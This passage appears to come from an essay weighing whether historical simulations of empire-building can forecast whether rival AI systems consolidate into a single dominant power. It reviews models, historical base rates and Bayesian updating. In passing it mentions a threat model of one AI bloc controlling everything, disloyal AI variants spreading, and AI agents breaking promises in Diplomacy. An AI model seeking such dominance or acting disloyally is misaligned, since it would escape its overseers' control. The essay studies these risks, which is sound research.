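If the blocks have 100 cells each and ρ is 0.8, the 7,941 cells are equivalent to about 99 independent cases. Both values are illustrative, and the true number of independent cases could be lower. The 7,941 cells also include each place three times, once for each era, and a region with an empire in one era may well have one in the next for the same reasons.

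Horse warfare spread only once, from one steppe, so there may be only a handful of independent cases for testing the claim that it caused the empires, and statistical corrections cannot add more.

### Different causes, same map

Three models that assume different causes fit essentially the same map of empires, explaining between 60% and 73% of the variance. Someone who starts out thinking that the three explanations are equally likely, and that each would produce the map with the same probability, should still think them equally likely after seeing it. Testing models against the map helps to eliminate explanations that fit badly, but it can't show which of the remaining ones is right.

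Pepinsky questions Cederman's model of war sizes by proposing a deliberately crude rival. In it, each country's leader alone decides on war and peace, and leaders become less willing to keep fighting as a war grows. Pepinsky argues that if leaders' preferences follow a certain bell-shaped distribution, small and large wars will occur in the same proportions as in Cederman's model. He calls his own assumptions wildly inaccurate, and asks whether the same might be true of a simulation that also gets the proportions right. He describes the rival model but doesn't run it. Cederman removed rules from his model one at a time and found that the fit got worse. This shows which rules his model needs for a good fit, but another model might fit as well without them.

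The same problem appears in work on ancient history. Wilkinson's *The Power Configuration Sequence of the Central World System, 1500–700 BC* classified the distribution of power in the ancient Near East at ten-year intervals. He found that the classical European balance-of-power model matched the sequence of arrangements but not the process that produced them.

Bennett's models and the 2013 model agree about where empires used to be, so the historical map gives no reason to prefer either. But they explain why empires break up differently, and that difference matters a great deal for AI. In Bennett's models, an empire breaks up when it has too many warriors for its land. An AI bloc that made new copies only when it had work for them would have no such surplus, so it might never break up. In the 2013 model, an empire breaks up because it outgrows its institutions, which a bloc of copies could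 still do.

Agreement between models is stronger evidence when their rules differ. Axelrod's actors extort tribute, Cederman's capitals annex provinces, and the states in the fractured-land model take one cell at a time. In all three, power became more concentrated when distance or terrain was no longer an obstacle. Bennett's work is an exception, since no state became dominant when all of them received the same improvements in logistics.

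Even the agreement among the three models is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three let a winner use what it gains to win again. This shared assumption may account for much of the result, so a fourth model that also made it would add very little evidence.

### How often has one power dominated?

Researchers can also check the simulations against how often real systems came under a single power. Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), in *The Balance of Power in World History*, point out that scholars developed balance-of-power theory from modern European history, so European history isn't evidence that the theory applies elsewhere. Testing a model on the data used to adjust it raises the same problem. Their book therefore collects eight case studies from other places and periods, including Assyria, ancient India, Mesoamerica and the Warring States of China.

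They also compared the theory with a larger historical database. *What can history tell us about the future of international relations?* (Oxford University Press, 2019) summarizes the book's findings, which cover more than forty state systems over 7,500 years. Balanced and unbalanced outcomes were about equally common, and most systems moved towards dominance by one power. Europe was exceptional because no single power ever dominated it. The book's nine contributors also published a joint article in the same year as the book, *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007).

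"Unbalanced" covers much more than universal empire, however. Wilkinson separates three kinds of dominance:

- *Unipolarity* means that there is one superpower, but the other states don't generally follow it.
- *Hegemony* means that the others keep their internal autonomy but accept its leadership.
- *Empire* means that one centralized state rules the whole system.

Most of the simulations recognize only the last of these, because they count a state as independent until it disappears.

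How often one power dominates depends heavily on whether dominance requires conquest. For the years from 930 to 730 BC, Wilkinson gives 21 snapshots of the Near East. Eight of them (38%) show a unipolar system under Assyria, and the other 13 show three or more great powers. None shows an empire, which would require conquest, and no empire appears anywhere in his full 800 years, although Egypt came close.

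| Source | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Johnson and colleagues' simulation | Runs that end with one state | Most of 200 |
| *Cycling in the Complexity of Early Societies* | Share of a run in which one polity holds every village | 35% at most |
| Fractured-land simulation | Runs in which China unites and Europe doesn't | All 30 |
| Kaufman and colleagues' historical survey | Unbalanced outcomes, including unipolarity | About half |
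| Wilkinson, 930–730 BC | Snapshots with one superpower | 8 of 21 |
| Wilkinson, 930–730 BC | Snapshots with a universal empire | 0 of 21 |

The historical figure of about half lies within the range of the simulations, but that range runs from almost never to almost always, so almost any historical figure would have fit.

The historical counts also have weaknesses. Wilkinson's 21 snapshots contain only five changes from one arrangement to another, so they are closer to six observations than to 21. Much of his evidence comes from conquerors' boasts. When there is a short gap in the records, he usually assumes that a state was busy with its own affairs, and when the gap lasts for centuries, he may infer that the state collapsed.

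Researchers can also disagree about much better documented cases. Oxford University Press's article claims that the Chinese empire never broke up again after 221 BC, but Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues use a count in which China was united for only about 54% of the time between then and 1911.

One half might still serve as a starting point for forecasting the future of AI. The figure is a good reason to doubt that rivals will always restore a balance, as Kenneth Waltz expected states to do in every century. It is a poor estimate of the chance that one AI system ends up controlling everything, because the count includes many dominant powers that never conquered their neighbours. According to the Oxford University Press article, lasting dominance has also depended on legitimacy, shared institutions and knowing when to stop. We do not know whether an AI bloc would need any of these.

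### How far should one more model change anyone's mind?

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that rival AI systems tend to consolidate, and a researcher then builds a model that shows consolidation. If the tendency is real, a model would have a 90% chance of showing it. A model would still have a 70% chance of showing consolidation if the tendency isn't real, because many models let states disappear but never return.

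The new belief should be

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.56

The result raises the person's belief from 50% to only about 56%, because the chance that a model would show consolidation even without a real tendency is high, at 70%. If that chance were only 20%, the same result would raise the belief to 82%.

The opposite result, with many powers surviving, would have been more informative because the model usually ends in empire. Under the original assumptions, many powers survive in 10% of runs if the tendency is real and 30% if it isn't. Seeing many survivors should therefore lower the probability that the tendency is real from 50% to 25%.

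Ten independent models that all showed consolidation would raise the belief to about 93%. But if all ten leave out secession, they may be closer to one model run ten times, and the belief should stay much nearer to 56%. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the true probabilities, but they suggest it would help to give each model a realistic way to reach the other outcome, for example by letting provinces leave or rivals ally.

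### The sceptics and the defenders

Pepinsky objects that simulations return the theory built into them, and he says the objection would apply equally to an army of graduate students doing the sums by hand. His worry is how little anyone knows about the rules of world politics. An engineer who simulates a wing can leave out birds and chairs because she knows from physics that only the air and the wing matter. A student of world politics has no comparable knowledge of what to leave out.

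Many scholars think that companies, ethnic groups, bureaucracies or individual leaders shape international politics, as well as states. Pepinsky argues that adding these actors to a model would introduce different causes, not just more detail.

With AI, it is even less clear who the actors are. They might be developers, the governments that host them, AI models, or groups of copies that happen to share a goal. Counting companies can give a very different number of powers from counting the AI models they rely on. Researchers have to choose what to count before they run a simulation, so those who treat each developer as a state are assuming an answer to one of the hardest questions.

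Cederman's defence, as Pepinsky reports it, is that a simulation exposes faulty reasoning and shows the conditions under which a claim holds. Someone who argues in words that AI rivals will balance one another also makes assumptions about who the actors are, whom they can reach and what a winner gains. In a program, a critic can find such an assumption and test it by changing it, which would be much harder with a verbal theory. Madge and colleagues changed a model so that states preferred weak neighbours, and the steppe no longer mattered.

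Defenders can also point to results that hold across many settings, such as China's early unification in the fractured-land model. Pepinsky accepts that simulations are useful for thinking through a problem, but warns against confusing an analogy with an analysis.

The defence works well for testing arguments. If someone claims that the ability to copy software makes a single winner inevitable, one run with several lasting survivors shows that the claim needs another premise. The defence works much less well for forecasts, because a clearly stated assumption can still be false.

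### From simulated states to AI forecasts

Recent writing about AI uses ideas from this tradition, but much of it claims less than a forecast would. Forethought's argument about lock-in mainly concerns what would be feasible. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) gives a condition for the spread of disloyal variants, but no probability that the condition will hold. Hammond and colleagues (2025) use past events as warnings.

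Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein come closer to forecasting, but their formula makes a single winner very unlikely or very likely depending on the times entered, so the forecast comes almost entirely from those estimates. The formula is still useful because it shows what people who disagree would need to estimate.

Chupilkin's 2026 experiment has an advantage over any simulation of kingdoms because it starts from the behaviour of real AI systems instead of assumed times. However, his game ends before any conquest.

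None of these works tests a model on the history of states and then runs it forward into the future. The fractured-land study gives some idea of how such an attempt might go wrong. Even though the actors in the Americas were still agrarian states, the model's rules put empires in the wrong parts of the region, largely because it lacked facts about maize and guano.

The researchers could correct these mistakes because they knew where the real empires had been. Someone who applies the model to AI systems has no such record to check it against. The model may also leave out factors more important than guano, since chips, electricity, passwords and export laws have no obvious equivalent in a grid of farmland.

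Researchers with access to an AI model can put it in the same situation a thousand times, which nobody can do with a government. They could measure how often AI agents keep promises, come to the aid of a victim or detect a disloyal copy, and use the results instead of guesses. Duffy and colleagues have begun this work by counting broken promises in Diplomacy.

Such measurements would make the rules in a simulation less arbitrary, though they would describe behaviour in a game with little at stake. Researchers would also have to repeat them for each new generation of models, and they couldn't run repeated trials on the companies and governments that decide how many chips each system gets.
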